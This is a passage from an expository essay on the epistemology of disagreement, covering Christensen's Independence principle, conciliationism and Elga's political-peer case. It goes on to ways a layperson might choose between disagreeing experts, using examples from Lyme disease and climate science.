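Suppose Independence required Ben to set aside only his answer of $43. He could still say that each share is $42.72 before rounding, so $45 can't be right. To prevent this, Christensen's 2011 version also covers the reasoning behind the answer. But it's hard to say where that reasoning ends. Splitting a restaurant bill takes a few lines of arithmetic, while Vera's forecast may draw on most of what she believes about the economy. If she sets all that aside, she may have little left to judge Paul with.

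In the same paper, Christensen suggests setting aside only the disputed steps. If Ruth agrees that the shares come to $42.72 before rounding but still insists on $45, Ben can use $42.72 against her. Christensen calls this a very rough attempt. Ben may not know which step they disagree on, and the rule doesn't cover steps that Ruth has neither accepted nor denied.

By 2018, Christensen wanted the principle to cover reasoning that people haven't done yet. Han van Wietmarschen had argued that when someone disagrees with your quick calculation, the disagreement casts doubt only on that calculation, so you could fairly rely on the same evidence in other ways. Christensen replies that the pilot might notice the altitude before reading the fuel gauges, and lack of oxygen could affect any calculation she then does. Similarly, people often know that an issue is controversial before they start to study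 it.

Under his 2018 wording, you leave out whatever support your evidence gives the claim if you have reason to think you would misjudge that support. You can still use facts about your reasoning, such as that you seemed to catch a trick, but you can't assume that you really caught one. Christensen called this "not nearly good enough", partly because the same evidence can bear both on the question and on how well someone has answered it.

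In the 2019 chapter *Formulating Independence*, Christensen illustrates this with a restaurant bill that has three 7s in it. If Ben knows that Ruth is bad at sums with 7s, he has a fair reason to trust her less this time. He couldn't use that reason if he had to ignore the figures on the bill. So he can consider the figures, but he must set aside what they imply about each person's share.

That still leaves the problem of how much evidence to set aside. Christensen imagines two people who disagree about whether volcanoes or a meteor killed the dinosaurs. The relevant evidence comes from geology, biology, astronomy and archaeology, and nobody could say exactly what it includes. His solution is to set aside everything that any of the evidence directly implies about the question, and then treat your own conclusion like an instrument reading. You ask how likely the claim is to be true, given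 that someone like you, in your condition, became this confident of it.

In his main example, Alicia is 99% sure of the answer to a logic puzzle about birthdays. Then she learns she has taken a drug that makes people's confident answers to such puzzles wrong 30% of the time. A confident answer from someone in her condition has a 70% chance of being right, so she should be about 70% confident.

Setting everything aside is less drastic than it seems, because sound reasoning can still count. Christensen describes a doctor whose blood test rules out one disease in an obvious way and another through complicated statistics. She then learns she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical reasoning. She is still a reliable instrument for the first disease and can stay confident that her patient doesn't have it, but she can't be so confident about the second.

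Ben's 91% on the trick question is the same kind of figure. When he sets the dice aside, he still knows which answers he and Ruth gave, something about how they reached them, and how often people in such positions are right. In many expert disputes, people don't know that last fact. Christensen suggests that when evidence about reliability is scarce, people may be entitled to some trust in their own thinking by default.

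Christensen admits that his 2019 version doesn't solve every problem. In one example, Isaac loathes his country's president and is sure he is a habitual liar. Isaac realises that his loathing may have distorted this opinion. But when he sets that opinion aside and asks whether the president's supporters are reliable, the same loathing may lead him to underrate them. Christensen thinks that Isaac should be less confident because of this, but he doesn't know how much less, or whether Isaac's self-doubt should ever stop.

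Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, proposes a narrower rule, that people set aside only the reasoning the disagreement calls into question. In one example, Rory and Max are equals on common historical knowledge, and Max tells Rory that the Black Death never happened. Under this rule, Rory can't reply that everybody learns about it at school, but she can cite a magazine article she has just read, because it goes beyond common knowledge. This partly answers Lord, since Rory can use some of her evidence directly. But Justin concedes that if Max had read the same article, and they were equally good readers, she couldn't use it against him. She would probably have to fall back on an explanation like Christensen's, such as that Max is joking.

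### Rating the people who reject Independence

Philosophers also disagree about Independence itself. Kelly, Lackey and Lord all reject it, and Christensen can't treat that as a reason to trust their judgment on the question less, because he would be breaking his own rule to defend it. A philosopher who holds the steadfast view isn't bound by that rule, and can say the arguments show that Christensen is wrong. But their disagreement is about whether that is a fair way to treat a peer.

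Christensen told Richard Marshall that, under conciliationism, he should not be highly confident in conciliationism itself, because his opponents are excellent philosophers. He says he is significantly less confident than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists agreed with him, though he suspects he is still "a bit more confident" than the view allows.

Christensen doesn't think this shows that conciliationism is false. He compares conciliationism with a rule he calls Minimal Humility. If you think casually about something for a few minutes while high and reach a conclusion, and then discover that 100 sober, smarter and better-informed people have thought hard about it and all independently rejected your conclusion, it would be irrational to keep believing it. This rule is very plausible, but you could come to believe it while high and then meet 100 such people who reject it. A rule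 can therefore be true even if following it would require some people to stop believing it. Christensen adds that the dispute over conciliationism is still a reason to doubt it, just as expert disagreement is a reason to doubt any philosophical view.

Dixon's *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024), which Justin discusses, takes the objection further. Dixon argues that if peers who disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it, and peers disagree about conciliationism, they should suspend belief in conciliationism. Any defence of the view will almost certainly rely on premises that peers also dispute, so they should suspend belief in those premises too.

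Justin replies that conciliationists don't have to treat belief as all or nothing. Suppose eight philosophers are 80% confident in conciliationism and two are 10% confident. If they all moved to the average, they would be 66% confident, so a few strong dissenters needn't force everyone to give up the view. Justin claims only that a rule of this kind could survive the objection, not that averaging is the right rule.

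He also argues that much of the criticism is about whether evidence of your own reliability should change what you believe about the subject at all, rather than about disagreement. That question matters just as much to a pilot short of oxygen. He leaves it open, but thinks that if the answer is yes, conciliationism probably follows.

Justin's reply to Dixon shows that philosophers could follow conciliationism without having to give it up. Whether they actually can depends on how many able philosophers accept it and how confident they are, and Justin himself describes its reception as largely negative.

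## Ann and Beth on abortion, where every related question is disputed too

Many philosophers reject conciliationism because they fear it would leave people with hardly any opinions. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree about most questions in ethics and politics, and if they all count as peers, it seems they should suspend judgment. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He replies that people in such disputes are rarely in a position to count their opponents as peers. He gives the example of Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum.

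Suppose Ann thinks abortion is morally permissible and Beth thinks it isn't. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights have an important place in the correct ethical theory. These are allied questions, whose answers tend to go together with the answer to the disputed one. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, as Independence requires, she still expects Beth to be the one who is wrong if they disagree about it.

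Ben was in a better position at the restaurant than Ann is, because after setting aside his answer of $43 he still had Ruth's past results, which had been checked with a calculator. Ann has a sort of track record for Beth too, but Ann herself judged which of Beth's answers were right.

Under Elga's equal weight view, Ann needn't give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own. If she thinks Beth has been wrong often enough about related questions, Beth's dissent should even make her more confident. Elga accepts that the people we count as peers on controversial questions will therefore mostly agree with us already. But he doesn't think this lets us ignore everyone else. Few people agree with their own political side about everything, so he expects many opponents to be close enough to peers that we should defer to them much more than most of us do.

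Elga applies the same reasoning to our past selves. People who have had a religious conversion, or have suddenly lost their faith, will think they used to be wrong about many related questions, and he says they should heavily discount what they used to believe. Before the change, they could have used the same reasoning to discount what they believe now.

### Beth can say the same about Ann

Ann's low opinion of Beth is fair only if Ann is entitled to assume that she is right about souls, infants and rights, and Beth disputes her views on all three. If Ann may not argue "Beth is wrong about abortion, so she is a poor judge of it", it's hard to see why she may argue "Beth is wrong about souls, infants and rights, so she is a poor judge of abortion", which replaces one disputed premise with three. Beth can judge Ann's answers to the same questions wrong and conclude that Ann is the poor judge.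 An onlooker with no views on these questions would learn only that Ann and Beth disagree about a lot.

Elga considers a version of this objection, on which Ann should treat the whole cluster of allied questions as one big question, set aside all her answers in it, and ask how reliable Beth is about it. He replies that there may be no fact about what Ann thinks of Beth once Ann has set so much aside. Suppose you know the singer Jennifer Lopez personally and have also read about her in the tabloids. You can set aside what you read and still say what you think of her, but you can't do the same with your belief that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it.

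Elga thinks Ann's views on the cluster are like the belief about the Earth, because they make up a large and central part of her moral and political outlook. Ann may know that Beth is good at maths and a shrewd film critic. But to use that knowledge, she would need a view about how well such abilities predict good moral judgment, which is part of the outlook she has set aside. Elga concludes that the equal weight view gives no definite verdict on the cluster, and so doesn't require Ann to suspend judgment about it.

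Simpson thinks this is backwards, because it means that a small disagreement with a like-minded friend should shake your confidence, while a deep one with somebody who sees the world differently needn't. He also doubts that setting aside the cluster of disputed questions leaves no grounds for rating the other person. He takes some of his friends' religious views more seriously than others' because those friends are especially thoughtful and well informed in general. Christensen has similar doubts, since Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the main arguments. He adds that as two people disagree about more questions, their grounds for rating each other shrink gradually, which doesn't fit well with the idea that at some point there is no longer any fact about how they rate each other.

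Simpson argues that even if Elga is right that there is no fact of the matter, Ann should be undecided about whether she or Beth is the better judge. Elga instead lets Ann go back to rating Beth as less reliable because of her answers to the allied questions, which is what the objection was about. Simpson seems right that having no opinion of Beth's reliability can't justify a low opinion of it.

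### How much of the verdict comes from Ann

Some made-up numbers show how strongly Ann's rating depends on her own answers. Suppose there are five allied yes-or-no questions. Ann is 95% sure of each of her answers, and Beth rejects all five. Before they compared answers, Ann thought Beth was equally likely to be a good judge, who gets such questions right 90% of the time, or to be guessing.

If Beth is a good judge, she has a 14% chance of disagreeing with Ann on any one question. That is the 9.5% chance that Ann is right and Beth wrong (0.95 × 0.10) plus the 4.5% chance that Ann is wrong and Beth right (0.05 × 0.90). If Beth is guessing, she will disagree half the time. Each disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that she is a good judge by 0.14 ÷ 0.50, or 0.28. If the five questions are separate tests, disagreeing on all of them lowers the odds to 0.28⁵, or about 0.0017 to 1, which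 is nearly 600 to 1 against her being a good judge.

But the questions may not be separate tests. Perhaps all five of Beth's answers follow from a single premise, for example that every human being has a soul from conception, and all five of Ann's follow from denying it. Then the five disagreements count as only one, and the odds are 0.28 to 1.

| What Ann assumes | Odds that Beth is a good judge | Chance that Beth is a good judge |
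|---|---|---|
| The five questions are separate tests, and Ann is 95% sure of each answer | 0.0017 to 1 | 0.2% |
| One premise produces all five answers, and Ann is 95% sure about it | 0.28 to 1 | 22% |
| Ann sets aside her own answers and treats each question as a toss-up | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the last row, Ann learns nothing from Beth's answers, because a good judge and a guesser are equally likely to give them. The whole drop from 50% to 22% or 0.2% comes from Ann's confidence that she herself is right.

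The drop makes a big difference to how confident Ann should be in her view on abortion. If she is 95% sure of that view too, disagreement from someone she knew to be 90% reliable should lower her confidence to about 68%, while disagreement from someone who is just guessing should leave it at 95%.

If Beth is just as sure of her own answers, and also started by giving Ann an even chance of being a good judge, she can use the same calculation to reach odds of nearly 600 to 1 that Ann is guessing. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, yet on each of the five questions one of them is 95% sure of something false.

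Ann could instead give herself the same chance of being a guesser as she gives Beth. If she treated the questions as separate tests, she would then be 99.8% sure that at least one of the two women is guessing, but have no idea which. Each would have about a one in three chance of being a good judge. Ann could break the tie if she had a reason, independent of her five answers, to trust her own moral judgment more than Beth's, like the almanac owner who knows which publisher the book came from.

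A further problem arises if the single premise also settles the question of abortion for both of them. Beth's answers to the five allied questions then give Ann no new evidence about her reliability, and if Ann marks her down for them, she is just marking her down for the disputed answer on abortion.

### What they still agree about

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, looks instead at what the two sides have in common. Imagine three people who disagree with you about abortion. The first agrees with you on every other moral question. The second is a political opponent who disagrees with you about many of them. The third is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. Vavova thinks the first person's disagreement should trouble you most and the sociopath's least, because the more moral views you share with someone, the stronger your independent reasons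 for thinking them as reliable as you are. You share no moral views with the sociopath that could give you such reasons.

This answers Simpson's complaint that Elga has things backwards. A like-minded friend's dissent matters more because you have good reason to think the friend is a competent judge, and that reason doesn't depend on who is right about abortion.

Ann and Beth probably share more than Elga's description suggests. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, points out that people who disagree about abortion still agree that slavery is wrong, and that it is wrong to torture and kill innocent people for fun. Cosker-Rowland thinks such background agreement is often enough for opponents to count each other as peers. Ann can use it without begging the question, because Beth accepts those answers too. But almost everyone gets these questions right, so Beth's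 answers distinguish her from the sociopath without showing how well she judges hard cases. Cosker-Rowland gives a better example, in which friends agree on almost everything, including difficult questions, but disagree about the moral status of animals.

Some related questions also have factual answers. Vavova notes that two people may disagree about the death penalty only because they disagree about whether it deters crime. Elga's list of questions linked to abortion includes the age at which humans begin to feel pain. If Ann and Beth each wrote down an answer to that question, and later research convinced them both, they could check those answers against the research instead of each judging her own. This might not help them much, though. Björkholm (2025), in *Deep moral disagreements and defective contexts*, describes deep disagreements as ones in which every attempt at a resolution just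 reveals new points of disagreement.

### No reason to trust, and a reason to distrust

Suppose Ann has looked for common ground and found very little. Under Simpson's rule, she would then move towards the middle, while under Christensen's she would move only as far as she has good independent reason to respect Beth's judgment.

Christensen rejects rules like Simpson's because they would let anybody undermine all your beliefs by disagreeing with them. He imagines a man in a tinfoil hat who says that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. The man rejects so many of your beliefs that you have almost no undisputed ones left to show that you are the saner one. Simpson's rule would make you revise nearly everything you believe, but Christensen's wouldn't, because you also have almost no undisputed beliefs left to show that the man is your equal.

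A similar problem comes up in real disputes. Cosker-Rowland describes an argument by Jason Decker and Daniel Groll about people who believe the Earth is only a few thousand years old. They trust their pastors over evolutionary biologists, and some think God planted the fossils to mislead us. Biologists couldn't know the Earth's age if they first had to prove their expertise in a way these people would accept.

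Christensen's rule gives Ann much less than Elga does. It may let her keep her view of abortion, but it doesn't entitle her to conclude that Beth is a bad judge. Vavova illustrates the same distinction with a leak in an office ceiling. You think an ice jam caused it, and someone you know nothing about disagrees. They may be a Californian who has never seen snow, or they may come from Wisconsin and know more about ice than you do. You have no reason to defer to them, but you also can't say that you are better placed to judge.

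Vavova reports Kieran Setiya's objection that if there is no fact about how reliable Ann should think Beth is, there may also be no fact about how confident Ann should be about abortion, which would be as bad as having to suspend judgment. Vavova replies that conciliationism covers only how to respond to one kind of evidence. She compares it to David Lewis's principle that your confidence in an event should match its objective chance if you know that chance. If you don't know it, the principle doesn't apply, but there may still be a fact about what you should believe.

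So Ann's confidence should depend on how good her original reasons were, and in a case like abortion those reasons may not be very good. Vavova thinks the evidence on hard moral questions is often unclear and the risk of bias high, so a modest person would have doubts even before anyone disagreed. Vavova concedes that standing firm just because conciliationism doesn't apply "smacks of a kind of epistemic narcissism". The concession is fair, because under Christensen's rule, the more of Ann's outlook Beth rejects, the less Ann has to worry about Beth's disagreement, whether or not Ann's outlook is any good.

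### When the charge is bias

Ann might say that she distrusts Beth for being biased, not for giving wrong answers. That sounds like the listener's point about Aksel's father. But Ann may have no evidence of bias apart from Beth's answers.

Thomas Kelly discusses charges like this in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), where he understands bias as a systematic departure from some standard, such as the truth. If Ann is right about the five allied questions, Beth's errors all lean the same way, so Ann seems committed to thinking Beth is biased, even if she knows nothing about Beth's upbringing, motives or way of reasoning. Kelly thinks calling someone biased is often a consequence of disagreeing with them. The charge may be true, but if Ann has inferred it from her own answers, it can't give her a further reason to believe them. Beth can likewise infer from her own answers that Ann is biased.

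*The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), by the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, describes several studies showing that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. In one, people who had taken a test thought that others' self-serving accounts of their results were biased, but saw no bias in their own equally self-serving accounts. Kelly's argument may explain part of this pattern. If Ann noticed that one of her opinions was biased, she would presumably change it, so the opinions she still holds will all look unbiased to her.

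A charge of bias is more useful if it rests on evidence independent of the disputed answers. Cosker-Rowland discusses Ben Sherman's attempt to find such evidence in the disputes over same-sex marriage and gender equality. Sherman argues that most opponents of equality hold their views dogmatically, favour the status quo and are subject to biases such as implicit prejudice, while most supporters don't have all these faults. Cosker-Rowland replies that many supporters are dogmatic too, and that rejecting the status quo isn't a sign of good judgment, since egoists also reject it. Sherman would also need stronger evidence that the other biases affect mainly one side. He is looking for the right kind of evidence, since researchers could measure dogmatism without first deciding who is right about marriage, though they would have to measure it on both sides.

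### A community that trusts those who agree

Doctors have argued for decades about whether Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) reports that most doctors think it can't, and tend to regard the minority who treat "chronic Lyme" as quacks. The minority think industry interests have swayed mainstream researchers. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the studies done by the other.

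O'Connor and Weatherall built a computer simulation to test whether mistrust alone could divide a community like this. Each simulated scientist chooses between two treatments. Treatment A is known to work half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and everyone sees all the results and updates their confidence. Those who favour A learn nothing from using it, since they already know how well it works.

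The scientists don't take each other's results at face value. The further apart two of them are in their confidence that B is better, the less sure each is that the other's reported results are real. If *d* is the gap between them, *m* is the strength of mistrust and *p* is how likely a scientist thought a result was before hearing the report, then afterwards the scientist is this sure that it really happened:

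1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 75% and *m* is 2. If a colleague with exactly the same confidence in B reports the result, the scientist is certain that it is real. If their confidence in B differs by 0.25, the scientist is 87.5% confident that the result is real. If it differs by 0.5 or more, the scientist's confidence in the result stays at 75%, so the report has no effect.

Without mistrust, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually on B. With mistrust, across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, only 40% of runs ended with everyone favouring B, and 10% ended with everyone favouring A. The other 50% ended with one group almost certain that B was better and the rest permanently favouring A, unmoved by the first group's evidence. These percentages depend on the settings, and a run counts as divided even if only one scientist still favours A. But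 stronger mistrust reliably led to more division and left more scientists with the wrong belief. Mistrust too weak to divide a community permanently still made agreement take two or three times as long on average.

In one of their examples, two scientists start out 60% and 30% confident in B. The first tries B ten times, and it works seven times. This raises the first scientist's confidence to 88%, but the second only partly trusts the result and moves to 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist will trust the next result even less.

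Everyone in this simulation is honest and equally competent, so nobody deserves the mistrust, but in real communities some sources do. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the research committee that tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and they cite another simulation in which scientists did better because they could learn to ignore a biased source. Their own results show that a community can split permanently without anyone being biased or incompetent if its members use agreement as their test of reliability, not that distrust is always a mistake. For Lyme disease, they suggest asking a neutral group of researchers to review the evidence, in the hope that each side would trust that group more easily than it trusts its opponents.

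Ann judges Beth on several questions at once, and *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018) extends the simulation to cover this. In one version, half the scientists start out certain of the truth on one question and half are certain of the opposite. They then form opinions on a second, unrelated question, trusting each other according to how closely they agree on both. When they divide over the second question, the new split tends to follow the old one more closely than when they treat the two questions separately. This happens only because the scientists listen more to those who already agree with them.

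This shows only one way such links could arise, and Weatherall and O'Connor don't deny that ideology can also produce them. But people do seem to carry distrust from one subject to another. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 study by Marks and colleagues, which found that people were less likely to trust someone who had done well on an academic task if they thought that person had different politics.

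If some of Beth's opinions go together for this reason, Ann has even less right to count them as five separate tests. Beth may have picked them up from the people she trusts, and they may not follow from a single premise. Ann may have picked up her own opinions in the same way.

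## A layperson who must choose between two experts

Suppose Nora has felt exhausted for months since a tick bite. One doctor tells her that Lyme disease can survive a short course of antibiotics and that she needs several more months of them. Another says the infection is gone and more antibiotics would only expose her to side effects. Nora has to choose between them, but she has no opinion about Lyme disease, so she can't judge either doctor less reliable for disagreeing with her, as Ann did with Beth.

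In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over another. Scientists can rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. Nora can't do this because she has no opinions of her own to compare. Goldman likens her to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and other experts' assessments of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

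### Arguments

Nora could listen to the two doctors argue. Goldman doubts she could judge their arguments directly, because much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether it is true. But she might notice that one doctor answers every objection while the other often doesn't. Goldman thinks this is a fallible sign that the first doctor knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give those without knowing more.

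Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, describes a German television debate that shows how little an audience may learn this way. In 2018 Germans were discussing whether to ban diesel cars from some cities to meet the EU limit on nitrogen oxides in the air. The German Society for Pneumology, drawing on 400 scientific papers, argued that even levels below the limit harm people who are old or ill. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, wrote a reply that 113 others signed, most of them doctors. He argued that if such small amounts were toxic, smokers would die within months, because they inhale concentrations a million times higher.

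In January 2019 Köhler appeared on a talk show with the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann. Köhler was quick-witted and seemed to have common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. Both were professors. The audience was baffled, and Grundmann thinks Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. Yet a few minutes on Wikipedia would have shown viewers that Wichmann researched the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never studied them. Most scientists in the field also agreed with Wichmann.

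Grundmann gives debating skill almost no weight because a quack may be as good at it as a real expert. If we count only good objections and correct answers, we need expertise to recognise them. Goldman's test is better than asking who sounded more convincing, but Nora would still have to tell an answer from something that only sounds like one.

### Counting experts

Nora could also count the doctors on each side, and she would find that most agree with the second one. But if everyone in a group copied one person's opinion, their agreement is no more evidence than that person's opinion alone. This would have been true of the 17 people who did the calculation at the restaurant if they had all copied a neighbour. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

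Suppose a specialist examines Nora and says her infection has gone. The specialist would say this 80% of the time if it had gone and 20% of the time if it hadn't, so the opinion multiplies the odds that it has gone by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If a second, equally accurate specialist examines her separately and agrees, that multiplies the odds by 4 again, for a total factor of 16.

Now suppose the second specialist repeats whatever the first one says. The second is then certain to agree, whether or not the infection has gone, so the agreement multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 1, which leaves them unchanged. A hundred such followers would also leave them unchanged, although each is as accurate as the leader. Agreement from a doctor who agrees with the leader only 40% of the time doesn't change the odds either, as long as that rate is the same when the leader is right as when the leader is wrong.

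A second opinion therefore helps Nora only if the second doctor would have been less likely to agree had the first one been wrong. The second doctor might, for example, have done a separate test or checked the first doctor's reasoning for mistakes. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that climate contrarians, who reject the mainstream view of global warming, often accept that most scientists disagree with them but attribute this to groupthink. To judge that charge, a layperson would need to know how much climate scientists rely on one another and whether it is too much. Some reliance is normal. Biologists accept the theory of evolution partly on trust, and members of a large research team often couldn't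 repeat each other's work. The right amount varies from field to field, and Levy thinks judging it requires detailed knowledge of the field.

### The credentials of climate researchers

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university grants a degree when its examiners are satisfied that the student has learned the methods and facts they consider basic. The degree is useful to Nora if the examiners know their subject, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the whole field has gone wrong.

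Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, compared the credentials of the two sides in the dispute over global warming. They collected the names of 1,372 researchers from public documents. The "convinced" group had helped write the 2007 scientific report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or had signed one of four statements supporting action on climate change. The "unconvinced" group had signed statements doubting that humans were causing much of the warming. Only three people were in both groups, two of them by mistake.

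The team counted each person's climate papers and how often other researchers had cited their work. They left out anyone with fewer than 20 papers, which removed about 80% of the unconvinced. According to Scientific American's *Experto Crede*, 908 researchers remained, of whom 93, or about 10%, were unconvinced. Among the 200 with the most climate papers, 2.5% were unconvinced. The 50 most published convinced researchers averaged 408 climate papers each, compared with 89 for the 50 most published unconvinced researchers.

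These percentages depend partly on who was on the lists. The study couldn't count people who had signed nothing and hadn't worked on the report, and IPCC authors are likely to be well published. Anderegg and colleagues say they got similar results when they used only the signed statements to identify the convinced. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) later surveyed scientists directly and found that 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. All of those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years thought so.

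But journal editors and reviewers decide who gets published, and other researchers decide whom to cite. If climate science shuts out dissenters, they will have few papers and citations however good their work is. Some contrarians said this was happening, citing stolen emails in which climate scientists talked about keeping certain papers out of the 2007 report. The papers got into the report anyway, according to Scientific American. Stephen Schneider, a longtime journal editor who co-wrote the study, called the charge "a data-free assertion of conspiracy" because the contrarians had no figures on how often journals rejected their papers. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) make a similar argument about groupthink in *Reply to Aarstad*. They are right that the critics hadn't shown any bias, but a lack of figures doesn't show that the journals were fair either.

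The team also had a better answer, based on qualifications that journals don't control. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented PhD or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of a sample of published climate scientists. Nearly half of the remaining unconvinced researchers specialised in geology. If journals were suppressing equally qualified people, the two groups should have had similar training. This evidence still depends on academic institutions, because universities award PhDs. But the unconvinced researchers had received theirs in 1977 on average, years before they signed a petition, so signing it could hardly have affected whether they got a degree.

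The difference in training is therefore a fairly independent but modest reason to trust the convinced group more. That group was better prepared to study the climate, but people with less suitable training are sometimes right.

### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks it is common sense that if only one of two witnesses has a reason to lie, we should trust the other more. Nora can often find out who pays an expert, and in some fields conclusions differ by funding source. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did.

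A bias that a whole field shares is harder for an outsider to spot. If researchers competing for grants all exaggerate how strong their evidence is, for instance, consulting more of them won't help. Each side in a long dispute also tends to accuse the other of bias. Contrarians criticized for their oil industry funding can reply that climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige.

A common answer is that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy replies that doing so would take years and the help of many laboratories, and that financial and social pressure could keep the project from starting. He argues that a layperson who doesn't know whom to trust can't settle the matter by looking at who has something to gain, though he doesn't think climate scientists are as compromised as the paid contrarians.

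### An eclipse in 2130

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Marking an expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right ones, but Goldman answers that a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy for anyone to check at another.

His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only have guessed whether this was true. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether the sky goes dark. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people who could never have made them can tell, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something they don't.

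A driver may likewise have no idea how to fix a car but can tell when it starts again. Luck is unlikely to explain many successful repairs, because there are usually far more ways to get a repair wrong than right. If an astronomer has proved reliable, it is also reasonable to give some trust to the students she has trained and to her opinion of other astronomers. This gives credentials and expert agreement a basis in demonstrated success, rather than in more credentials and agreement.

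The same test is possible for climate science. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. The website Skeptical Science reports that 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, while four were too warm and three too cool. In nearly half of the 17, the modellers had assumed greenhouse gas emissions quite different from the real ones. Emissions depend on people's choices, whereas a climate model is meant to calculate how much warming a given amount of gas will cause. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for such differences, the projections matched observations better.

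This is a better reply to the charge of suppression than any count of papers, because journal editors have no control over whether the planet warms. A layperson can compare an old projection with a graph of temperatures, but still has to trust researchers to correct for emissions. Some contrarians also claim that scientists have manipulated the temperature record.

### What a good record can't show

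Many experts make few predictions that an outsider could check. Grundmann gives historians, mathematicians and philosophers as examples, and adds that many scientific predictions come true or fail only in a laboratory, where a layperson may not understand the result. Even when experts' track records exist, people may not have time to find them. Goldman points out that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

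A success may also show less than it seems to. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new ones work well, the mechanic is probably good at fitting brake pads, but you still don't know whether you needed new ones. Similarly, if Nora takes antibiotics for six months and feels better, she might have recovered without them.

In other cases experts can't agree on what happened even afterwards. Levy mentions the COVID lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the virus but may have caused others through isolation and lost income. To decide which experts had been right about lockdowns, a layperson would first have to settle a question that still divides the experts. Levy also suspects that clear track records are rare in lasting disputes because people would probably have used such a record to end the dispute.

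Short records are unreliable too. If 30 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will get all five right. With 20 questions, the chance that anyone in the group gets a perfect score is about 0.003%. An expert who became famous for a few bold predictions may just have been lucky, in a large group of people making predictions.

Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show that luck can do damage even when everyone's record is public and correctly scored. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, they all toss the coin once and revise their opinions, some more accurately than others. The program scores their predictions of the next toss and shows everyone the average scores. In one version, the scientists rate each other but rely entirely on their own tosses. In another,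 most of them also move partway towards the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records.

Listening to the most successful colleagues made the scientists less accurate on average and weakened the link between being highly regarded and being right. Early on, some scientists have good records by luck, and their mistakes spread as others adopt similar opinions. Soon everyone's opinions are so similar that further tosses can hardly show who is better.

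Waiting was the most effective remedy. When the scientists ignored each other's opinions for the first 50 rounds, listening to each other afterwards made them much more accurate. Having half of them choose their advisers at random helped a little. Huang admits that real scientists often can't wait, because experiments are expensive and nobody wants to ignore a well-known result.

The simulation gives reason to be wary of trusting whoever experts admire, as Nora would if she asked doctors to recommend a specialist. It gives less reason to avoid using track records directly. When the simulated scientists formed their opinions alone, good track records came to identify the most accurate of them. And where opinions have already converged, picking the second-best expert does little extra harm, because all the experts share the serious errors.

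### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

Levy concludes from these difficulties that laypeople who use Goldman's list to settle a dispute between experts are doing much the same thing as experts who judge questions outside their own field, but with even less training. Philosophers call such experts "epistemic trespassers". An example is a virologist who decides whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Trespassers are usually less reliable than the experts whose field it is.

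Levy doesn't deny that people use evidence like this and can gain knowledge from it, but he thinks they use it to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the main universities and newspapers will trust the experts they endorse. Someone who trusts Fox News will see a guest's job title on the screen and trust the guest. Both have considered credentials. If one of them trusts the wrong expert, Levy thinks the likely reason is that they already trusted the wrong institutions, and that checking more carefully wouldn't have helped. He advises people to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful advice. He would rather make reliable sources easier to recognise, much as trade associations and food laws once helped shoppers who could no longer know every seller personally.

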